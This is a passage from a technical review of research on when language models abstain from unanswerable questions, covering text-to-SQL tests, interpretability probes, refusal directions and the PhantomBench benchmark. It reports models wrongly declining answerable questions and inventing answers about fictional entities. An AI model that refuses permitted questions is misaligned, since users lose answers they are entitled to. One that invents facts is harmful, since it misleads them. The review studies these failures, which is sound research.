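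With the mild warning, models detected 92.3% of contradictions between the question and the schema, but only 58.6% of the cases where the schema lacked something the question needed. When they missed a flaw, they usually made an assumption. For example, a model might turn a request for the "person with id 5" into a query about the actor with that id, although nothing in the database indicates that "person" means "actor".

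ABISS reports better results, although most of its ten models are smaller. On average, the models acceptably explained the gap for 82.4% of the unanswerable questions in one of its two datasets, and for 89.7% when the prompt included the correct category of problem. The prompts always described unanswerable questions and how to respond to them, which probably explains much of the difference from PremiseSQL. *Query Carefully* (2025) also used explicit rules for when not to answer questions about a biomedical database. Adding unanswerable examples to the prompt did not reduce its system's performance.

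Developers can also train a model for a single database. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a carmaker's business data. They made unanswerable examples by deleting columns from the schema in the prompt or by asking for undefined measures such as "High-Intent Leads". They fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 examples of all kinds and then used reinforcement learning.

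| Model | Missing column declined | Undefined measure declined | Standard questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 0% | 0% | 14.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 42.4% | 86.1% | 62.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, not trained on this data | 18.6% | 87.5% | 60.6% |

The test questions came from the same synthetic collection as the training questions, so these results don't show how the model would handle real employees' questions or another company's database. The reward for a refusal also depended on its similarity to a reference refusal, which favors learning the expected wording. But in some training examples, the researchers moved a column to another table instead of deleting it, so the model couldn't treat every altered schema as a reason to decline. The model answered 93.2% of these questions correctly.

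In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a probe to detect unanswerable questions before the model writes any SQL. The probe's F1 averaged about 88 across four datasets, one of which used text passages instead of a database. They trained a separate probe for each dataset and list generalization to other subjects as a limitation. The probe also failed to flag some questions when the database held only a close substitute for the missing data, such as a "revenue" column for a question about gross profit.

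Another text-to-SQL test, *TrustSQL* (2024), subtracts points for errors, but half of its questions are infeasible, so a system that always abstains scores 50 no matter how large the penalty is.

### What a database can confirm

Checks against a database can prove that some queries are wrong, but not that a query means what the reader intended. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which GPT-4 writes a query, a program checks it, and GPT-4 revises it up to a fixed limit. Some of the checks are conclusive, such as finding a syntax error or a relation that the schema lacks. Others only suggest a mistake, such as finding that the query returns nothing or that it becomes a different question when a language model translates it back into English.

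An earlier system treated an empty result as a mistake and kept revising the query until it found an answer. When a fact is missing, such a system replaces a correct query with a wrong one.

Sawhney and colleagues tested their system on 500 GrailQAbility questions after giving it only 100 labeled examples of this kind, plus training data from another set of questions. On a measure slightly looser than exact match, it scored 61.2% on answerable questions and 59.2% on unanswerable ones. RetinaQA, under the same conditions, scored 26.0% and 58.4%. Both systems did much worse on missing facts than on missing relations and types. Sawhney and colleagues' system scored 36.5% on missing facts and RetinaQA scored 14.1%, so RetinaQA's earlier strength depended on having many training examples.

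Translating the query back into English was the most important check. On a related test, removing this check lowered the score for 50 unanswerable questions from 62% to 10%. It depends on a language model's judgment, which was right about 94% of the time in a sample.

Confirming that a question has no valid query is also difficult. Sawhney and colleagues found that some questions in that related test, which uses the same reduced graph as GrailQAbility, were wrongly labeled "unanswerable" because a second reasonable query survived the deletions. For ABISS, Sullutrone and colleagues had several language models try to write a correct query for each question and discarded the question if one succeeded. They note that this doesn't prove the remaining questions are unanswerable.

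Even so, an explicit knowledge base allows checks that a language model's memory doesn't. A developer can list every relation in the library's graph, delete the Saturday hours, and run the reference query to confirm they are gone. If the desk then gives a closing time, the developer knows the answer didn't come from that record. A language model has no such list, so its failure to answer doesn't prove that the fact is absent.

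Knowing that a model has stored the relevant facts also isn't enough to predict how it will respond. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a knowledge graph to create unanswerable questions together with related facts. Language models handled the questions inconsistently even when they had stored the related facts. Supplying facts from outside could help, but the models still didn't make full use of them.

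## Do models carry an internal signal that they lack the answer?

A developer can't list the facts that a language model has stored, but can inspect its activations, the numbers that each of the model's layers computes for every token in a question. If some pattern in the activations shows that the model lacks an answer, a developer could use that pattern to make the model abstain when it would otherwise guess.

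### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such patterns in Gemma 2, a family of open models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a list of activations x into a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, and each a measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. The last term, b, is constant. Training keeps most of the a's at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

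The researchers asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on the two groups. A few features separated known from unknown names across all four subjects, most clearly in the middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

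These features also affect what the model does. With the unknown-name direction added to its activations, the two-billion-parameter chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. With that direction removed from its weights, it declined far fewer questions. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent details about a nonexistent athlete. The effects were weaker in larger models. The added directions were also about twice as large as the activations, so the experiment shows what the features can do, but not how much they matter in normal use.

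Part of the effect involves attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. When Gemma answers a question about a known name, certain heads carry facts from the name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less even to known ones. The signal therefore seems to suppress recall as well as make abstention more likely.

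The researchers found these features in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to chat or decline questions. Later training probably taught the model to use a signal it already had, which may help explain why fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change abstention so much.

### How a half-familiar name leads to an invented answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model talks with a user, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. If someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so the default features stay active and the model says it can't find a record of him. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppresses them and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the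 "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport.

A familiar name can suppress the default even if the model doesn't know the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated some of the "known" features. Once the model had begun to answer, a famous paper in his field was a plausible guess. The model declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher, and it also declined the Karpathy question when the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough.

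This account is incomplete and based on a few prompts. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect.

Still, it suggests which mistakes to expect from the library's help desk. A model that has read a lot about the Harbor Street branch will recognize its name even if none of that text mentioned the architect. It may therefore invent an architect for Harbor Street but decline the same question about the made-up Quenvar Street. A test that uses only invented names would miss this problem, because a model can pass by declining whenever it doesn't recognize the name.

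Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the answer rather than the name. In an older Gemma chat model, they found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Among questions the model tried to answer, this feature predicted errors better than chance but not reliably, with an AUROC of 0.73.

### The commit-abstain margin

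If models have such signals, why do they still answer? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before a model writes its first token. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Some tokens, such as the start of "Unsure", usually begin an abstention. The researchers treat all others as the beginning of an answer and define the commit-abstain margin as

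Δ = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token.

The model favors answering if the margin Δ is 0 or more, and abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its most likely abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched the models' later choice to answer or abstain.

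The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets: a set of questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0, and a version of MuSiQue in which some questions are missing a supporting document. The margin's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 and averaged 0.81. Even so, the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

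The models erred toward abstaining about as often as toward answering, although Nguyen and colleagues present the problem as a failure to abstain. On the test questions, the margin favored abstaining for 32% of the answerable ones and answering for 30% of the unanswerable ones.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and its MLP layers, which process each token separately. To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each one a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every dial toward 1 and, in a separate run, toward 0. The paper calls the components whose dials resisted these pushes the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5% of all components.

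According to the paper, some of these components promote answering and tend to act in earlier layers. Others promote abstaining, but they act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The evidence is mixed. As expected, amplifying the answer-promoting components up to three times cut false abstentions from 32% to 21% and raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting ones had the opposite effect.

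Removing the answer-promoting components mostly made the models answer more, when it was expected to make them abstain more. The models switched from abstaining to answering in 31.7% of cases and from answering to abstaining in only 3.4%. The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. These components apparently help the model tell the questions apart, so describing them as a push toward answering is too simple.

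The circuit is still useful for improving decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network that uses the contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable. The table gives averages over the ten models and three datasets, calculated from the paper's results for each model. HaMI is an existing detector that uses a model's full activations.

| Decision based on | Correct decisions |
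|---|---|
| The sign of the margin | 69.2% |
| A network reading the same number of other components | 69.4% |
| HaMI | 79.2% |
| A network reading the circuit | 81.4% |

The network improved on the margin by 12.2 percentage points. Other components gave almost no improvement, so the choice of components mattered, but HaMI came within about two points without using the circuit. The network cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging by the accuracy figures, the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering questions that the model would have wrongly declined.

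On HotpotQA and SelfAware, two datasets not used in its training, the network's decisions were correct 6.9 percentage points more often on average than decisions based on the margin. The study covers only questions that a passage doesn't answer or that no one can answer, so it doesn't test whether the circuit can detect that a model has forgotten the answer to an answerable question, such as when Harbor Street opened.

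### A single direction for unanswerable questions

A detector can be much simpler than a neural network. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used only the difference between two averages:

v = average activations on unanswerable questions − average activations on answerable questions.

They calculated v for every layer and for several token positions just before the response. They then added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the response "unanswerable". A new question's score is the dot product of its activations with v scaled to length 1. The detector flags the question if the score is above a cutoff.

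Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) on unanswerable questions and (1, −1) on answerable ones. Then v is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A question with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, so a cutoff halfway between them is 2.3. The question scores below the cutoff, so the detector would treat it as answerable.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using four datasets of questions and passages. They compared it with logistic regression, which learns a separate weight for each activation. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the regression identified about 87% of unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On datasets not used in training, recall fell by an average of 30.2% for the regression and 7.4% for the direction.

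Recall alone exaggerates the difference, because a detector that flags every question has perfect recall. Lavi and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. By this measure, a direction taken from another dataset did better than the regression on three of the four datasets, by 1.8% to 11.9%. On MuSiQue, the regression did better by 8.4% to 12.2%.

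The direction probably transfers better because it has less freedom to fit one dataset. A regression with thousands of weights can use any difference between the two groups of training examples, including the wording of the questions. The direction is set by the difference between the two groups' averages, and the researchers chose it for its effect on the model's response.

A direction made from one dataset still needs a new cutoff when used on another, since scores that are high on one dataset may be ordinary on another. When the researchers chose the cutoff using labeled examples from the target dataset, the direction performed only 2.6% worse on average than one made from the target dataset itself. So a library could reuse a direction made from public data, but it would need some labeled questions of its own to set the cutoff.

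With new cutoffs, the directions also worked fairly well on SelfAware, with F1 scores between 71% and 79%. They scored only 59% to 62% on CREPE, a set of questions with false premises. A passage that lacks an answer and a question that assumes something false may produce different signals.

Adding the direction at full strength made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. This shows that the direction can cause abstention, but it doesn't prove that the direction represents missing information, because a direction that only made the models more likely to write "unanswerable" would have the same effect.

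### Recalling something and being right

A model can also be wrong because it recalls something related to the question. Texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, so a model may answer that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. By contrast, if it answers that an obscure person called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is probably guessing a city.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether activations reveal both kinds of error. They gave two open models 12,293 unfinished factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the wrong answers as follows:

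1. They ran the sentence again while blocking attention to the subject's name, so that the model could not use the name when choosing its answer.
2. They measured how much this changed the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
3. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because it depended heavily on the subject. Otherwise they called it "unassociated".

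Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
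| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five signals detected the guesses well, but the model's own probabilities were useless for detecting associated errors, and even the best probe was unreliable. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

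Associated errors are most common on popular subjects. Among the least popular third or so of subjects, associated errors made up only 1% of all answers and unassociated errors made up 94%. In the most popular group, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so about three in ten errors were the hard-to-detect kind. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often, which makes these errors more important than their overall number suggests.

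The same difference affects training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The trained model declined 82% of new questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly.

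Training on 1,000 associated errors instead didn't solve the problem. That model declined only 33% of questions with new associated errors and 23.5% of those with unassociated ones. Adding more examples of confident mistakes to a training set may therefore do little to prevent them.

This is a problem for methods such as R-Tuning, which treat every wrong answer as a sign that the model doesn't know. For some of those answers, the activations look much like those for facts the model knows. An associated error could also explain why a model in Becker and colleagues' study gave the same wrong song title ten times in a row.

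### Does the sorting produce the result?

Cheang and colleagues used attention to sort the errors, so it is unsurprising that associated errors and correct answers both rely strongly on attention to the name. They classed errors as associated when blocking that attention had a larger effect on them than on a typical correct answer.

The researchers acknowledge this and point to two other tests, in which they damaged the activations at the subject's name and at the last token. They had used neither for sorting. In both, associated errors again behaved like correct answers and unassociated errors did not. The test at the subject's name is only partly independent, because information from the name reaches the answer mainly through the attention that the sorting blocked.

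The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence, because the sorting doesn't guarantee that a model trained on associated errors will fail to recognize new ones. The activations could have contained a separate sign of falsehood, but if they did, 1,000 examples weren't enough for the model to learn to use it.

The sorting limits how far the conclusion extends. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, and the researchers chose them for a property they share with correct answers. Most of the model's errors were guesses that a probe could detect. A developer might still catch many errors with a probe, but should report results for popular subjects separately and check those answers against documents or a database.

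The experiments used short factual sentences and two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. They don't show whether a larger model that reasons before answering would detect that it had confused Chicago with Honolulu.

### Do abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism?

A library help desk might say "Sorry, I can't help with that" when it doesn't know the answer or when it must withhold private information, such as another borrower's address. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for both kinds of refusal, training one could change the other. Lim and colleagues had already found that intervening on one kind can disrupt the other, and two more studies from 2026 compared the internal directions associated with each.

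In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, the model should decline one prompt because it lacks the knowledge, decline another for safety, and answer the other two. For example, a set might ask for the phone numbers of a fictional person, a real private person and two public offices. For each kind of refusal, they took the average activations on the prompts the model should decline and subtracted the average on the matching answerable prompts. This gave one direction for lack of knowledge and one for safety.

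At the layer where the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Probes trained to recognize safety refusals were right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

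The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it forms later. Consistent with this, the shared direction made words like "sorry" more likely, while the difference between the directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found much less overlap. They made pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible except in the reason for abstaining, which was an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or a safety concern. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most effective directions for missing knowledge and safety had a similarity of only 0.19. Even that is unlikely to be chance, since a random direction's similarity to these directions was about 0, give or take 0.02.

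The prompts may explain part of the difference. Son and colleagues took their knowledge prompts from sensitive areas such as personal data and cybersecurity, so a request for a fictional person's phone number might also raise a privacy concern. Itai and colleagues used ordinary trivia questions and replaced real names with fictional ones. The high similarity Son and colleagues found may therefore overstate the overlap for everyday questions. But the studies also used different models, and the 0.19 figure comes from comparing directions from two different layers, which could lower it.

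Even a small overlap between the safety and missing-knowledge directions can affect behavior. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, a nonexistent character, in the movie *When We First Met*. The model said it couldn't recall her. After they subtracted the safety direction from its activations, it invented an actress called Emily Lacey. Changing the missing-knowledge direction also affected safety refusals, but changing the direction for ambiguous questions did not. Developers who suppress "I don't know" answers, perhaps to reduce false abstentions, should therefore check that the model still declines harmful requests.

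## Do detectors learn the traces of how the negatives were made?

If developers make every unanswerable training example with the same kind of edit, a detector can succeed by recognizing the edit. Suppose a library trains its help-desk model on web pages with the Saturday hours deleted, leaving a blank after the word "Saturday". The model can learn to abstain whenever there is a blank, and it will do very well on test pages edited the same way. But when a branch publishes a page that never mentioned Saturdays, the model invents a closing time because the page has no blank.

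A common check is to hide the page and have a model predict from the question alone whether the page answers it. Suppose half of the library's test questions are unanswerable, a model given only the questions labels 80% of them correctly, and the full system, which is also given the pages, labels 88% correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right, so the model can predict many of the labels from the wording of the questions.

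If the test is large enough to rule out luck, the extra eight points show that the full system uses something besides the wording. This could be the missing fact, but it could also be a blank line or an unusually short page. The eight points also don't reveal how much of the 88% comes from the page, because the page and the wording often point to the same label. Here are two systems with the same total, per 100 questions:

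| System | Right on the 80 questions that the wording gives away | Right on the other 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the wording | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Reads the page | 70 | 18 | 88 |

On the 20 questions with misleading wording, the system that follows the wording does worse than guessing, while the system that reads the page is about as accurate as it is on the other questions. The score on those 20 questions is therefore more informative than the eight-point difference.

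### Clues in questions and passages

Wording can predict the label even when nobody has edited the questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* compared a small language model that saw only the question with leading systems of the time, which also saw the document. The table shows how often each correctly predicted whether a question was answerable. The questions in Natural Questions and TyDi QA come from people who wanted to know the answer, whereas SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions were deliberately written to resemble answerable ones.

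| Dataset | Always giving the most common label | Question only | Question and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

The researchers read 50 of the Natural Questions examples that both models got right. About a third were too vague or weren't valid questions. Another 13% contained giveaway phrases such as "which of the following", and 14% required complex reasoning, such as finding the "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Labelers often mark requests for lists as unanswerable because no single paragraph has the whole answer.

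Some of these clues are legitimate, since a question can be too vague to answer whatever the document contains. But they don't help with a clear question about Sunday hours. SQuAD 2.0's writers made the clues in their wording harder to detect, and seeing the paragraph raised the score by 31 points.

Missing passages can also reveal that a question is unanswerable. In a 2026 task at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, systems had to answer the last question in a conversation from given passages. Of the 507 test items, 97 were unanswerable, and none of those 97 came with passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which combined seven language models. Whenever the passages were missing, a fixed rule replaced the models' output with "I don't have an answer." The system therefore earned perfect scores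 on the unanswerable questions without judging what any passage contained.

The team itself reported the flaw and recommended adding irrelevant passages to future versions. The rule wasn't the only reason for the system's success, since the system also did slightly better on answerable questions than the team's best single model. Language models also don't always use such an obvious cue. One of the seven models, with seven billion parameters, declined only 54% of the unanswerable questions when used alone.

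Missing passages can also weaken training. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of probes on the same questions and labels, but left out the passages for the unanswerable questions when training one probe in each pair. They then calibrated both probes on the same labeled examples with passages and tested them on new ones. On SQuAD 2.0, keeping the passages in training raised the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.934 for Gemma 2 9B.

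Adjusting a threshold can't close this gap in ranking. But the probes trained without passages ranked new questions fairly well, so they must have learned more than whether any text was present. When the validation examples also lacked passages, scores were nearly perfect at every layer the researchers tried, so a test with the same flaw as the training data would have hidden the problem.

A second dataset, RepLiQA, uses invented documents. Keeping the passages in RepLiQA also helped a classifier that saw only the number of words in the question and passage, so some of the probes' improvement on this dataset may come from length.

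### The Approximate Question-side Effect

When a model answers from memory, there is no passage to hide, but the question can still reveal whether the model is likely to fail. Seo and colleagues introduced the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) to measure this. They start with a classifier φ that reads a language model's activations s and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If A is the classifier's score, such as its AUROC, then

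model-side part ≈ A(φ(s)) − AQE.

To estimate the AQE, they train a second classifier to predict the language model's mistakes, using a representation of the question from Sentence-BERT instead of the language model's activations. Sentence-BERT is a text model with only 22.7 million parameters, which is probably too small to store most of the answers, so the classifier's predictions should depend on general features of the question, such as its subject and format.

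The researchers applied this to Llama 3 8B. They also made harder versions of four datasets by using different subjects for training and testing, or by removing easily guessed question types. The table gives AUROCs, with the differences calculated before rounding. The paper gives two values for the original HotpotQA.

| Dataset and version | Question only (AQE) | Probe on Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
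| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects in the test | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new subjects and no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.68 or 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Explain, original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects in the test | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

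Question-only scores on two more datasets, HaluEval and SimpleQuestions, were also about 0.68.

One ParaRel question is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Llama's correct answers to such questions are therefore often marked wrong, and a classifier can learn to predict failure whenever a question is about someone's field. In Mintaka, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of numerical ones, so a classifier can also use a question's format to predict failure.

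Subtracting the AQE assumes that question-side and model-side information contribute separately, but they often overlap. Suppose the help desk's model knows everything about the old branches and nothing about the new ones. A question-only classifier could learn which branches cause mistakes and score a perfect 1.0. A probe that detected the missing knowledge directly would also score 1.0, so the difference would be 0, as though the probe had detected nothing about the model.

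Seo and colleagues present the AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a way of dividing credit among factors that work together. A full Shapley value would average the gain from adding the model-side information first with the gain from adding it last. The AQE uses only the gain from adding it last, so the question gets all of the shared credit. The AQE could also give the question too little credit, because Sentence-BERT may miss clues that a larger model would find. The AQE is more useful as a warning about a dataset than as a measure of self-knowledge. On the original ParaRel, for instance, an AUROC of 0.83 is no evidence that a detector uses any information about the model.

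The researchers also tested a confidence score that can carry little information about the question. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the original ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for the probe. On new subjects, the score rose to 0.73 and the probe fell to 0.70.

### Penalizing confidence on damaged text

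If models rely on the wrong features, developers could try training them to be unsure when the right ones are missing. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) tested this on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had to find answers in SQuAD passages. The researchers damaged the text in four ways: deleting words such as "the" and "of", deleting the question, shuffling the words in each sentence, and shuffling the sentences.

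The models relied less on the damaged features than people did. With shuffled words, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 29.3, while people scored 10.8. Training then minimized

ordinary loss − λ × H(answer | damaged text),

where H is the entropy of the model's predictions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like outlier exposure, this pushes the model to spread its probability evenly when it shouldn't be confident. The table shows BERT's average entropy, which can't exceed 11.9. Higher values mean less confidence.

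| Damage used in training | Tested with small words deleted | Tested with question deleted | Tested with words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Small words deleted | 11.9 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Question deleted | 3.7 | 11.9 | 4.3 |
| Words shuffled | 11.9 | 7.4 | 11.9 |

BERT learned to give low-confidence answers for each kind of damage in the table when it was trained on that kind. Training on deleted questions had little effect on the other kinds, and vice versa. Training on either deleted words or shuffled words did carry over to the other, perhaps because both break the grammar. BERT never learned to detect shuffled sentences.

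Training on all four kinds at once didn't improve performance on new data. On five other datasets, BERT's scores rose by less than one point or fell. RoBERTa's F1 dropped from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions and from 30.7 to 14.4 on SearchQA, and didn't improve on the other three. The models are old and small, and the task was finding answers rather than abstaining. Even so, the results show that a model can become cautious about particular kinds of damage without getting better at reading ordinary text.

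### PhantomBench and its 62,411 invented concepts

Using invented names avoids damaged text, but the names can look odd. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tried to make plausible names by recombining parts of real ones from 17 sources in medicine, science, law, events and creative works.

For technical terms, a program replaced half of the words with other words or blends. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" with "macromolecule". For events and other named things, it combined a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer phrase, such as "Wagner".

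This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched for each one, in several capitalizations, in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded the 28% that appeared at least once. They then limited how often each pattern could appear, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 named things.

A name may be real without appearing in the collection, which covers text only up to 2023. The researchers therefore ran two more checks on a subset of 2,260 names. A language model with web search flagged 4.6% as real. The other check found 6.9% in the collection under a slightly different form, though some of those forms meant something else. Removing the flagged names changed no model's results by more than two percentage points.

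Two people also rated a sample of the names. They found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but they rated invented events and other named things as less specific, with an average of 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for real ones. A detector may be able to use this difference, although the sample contained only 12 real names of this kind.

The researchers asked models about the names in two ways. "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" leaves the matter open, while "What does 'X' mean?" presumes that X exists. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and any other response counted as a hallucination. Across six open models and the full set of names, the hallucination rate was 16% for questions about existence and 33% for questions about meaning. Here are the rates for some of the 23 models tested, on a subset of 1,060 terms:

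| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where did it begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

GPT-OSS nearly always identified a term as fake when asked directly, but it accepted the premise of most questions that presumed the term was real. A test with only existence questions would therefore badly overestimate how often this model abstains in practice. The presumption doesn't fully explain the errors, since Llama did better on questions about dates and places, which also presume the term is real, than on questions about existence. Questions about meaning may be harder because they allow more possible answers and because a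 model can guess a meaning from the parts of the name.

Larger and more specialized models weren't reliably better. Llama 3 70B hallucinated on 51% of the questions about a term's meaning, about twice as often as the 8B version. Medical training lowered the average rate from 90% to 47% for one model but raised it from 67% to 76% for another. In a sample of 64 abstentions, about one in six included a false claim about something related.

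#### Do models that doubt fakes also doubt real things?

A model could do well on PhantomBench by abstaining on every question. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about common concepts, which appear at least 500 times in the document collection. Most models abstained much more often on the fake concepts than on the real ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which were the best at abstaining on fake concepts, also tended to abstain more than the other models on real ones, so some of their success probably comes from a general tendency to abstain. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, because a question about where a scientific term "took place" may have no sensible answer.

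Models hallucinated more often about fake names that a language model assigned a higher probability and about those closer to the real name they came from. Both correlations were only about 0.2, so how natural a name looks explains little of the variation, but odd-looking names do make the test somewhat easier.

#### Fakes as stand-ins for rare concepts

Testing models on rare real concepts is difficult because someone has to find the correct answers, whereas any confident description of a fake concept is wrong. Jung and Gonen argue that fakes can stand in for rare concepts, which they define as those with no more than 15 matches in the collection. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of concept. The rates for fakes correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.31 with those for common ones. Models also abstained on fakes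 and rare concepts in similar ways, such as by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

This is good evidence that a model's caution about fakes predicts its caution about rare things, but it doesn't show that the caution is correct. A model should always abstain on fakes, whereas it may have learned the real definition of a rare concept, so the right response varies among rare concepts. Fakes also can't test how a model handles a familiar name when it lacks the requested fact.

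### Test designs that separate the explanations

To find out whether a detector responds to missing facts or to edits, developers can include edits that leave the answer in place. Suppose the library's desk gets the question "When does Harbor Street close on Saturday?" with four different pages:

| Page | Correct response | Response of a desk that detects edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
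| Saturday hours deleted | Abstain | Abstain |
| Parking notice deleted | 4 p.m. | Abstains |
| Written without Saturday hours | Abstain | Invents a time |

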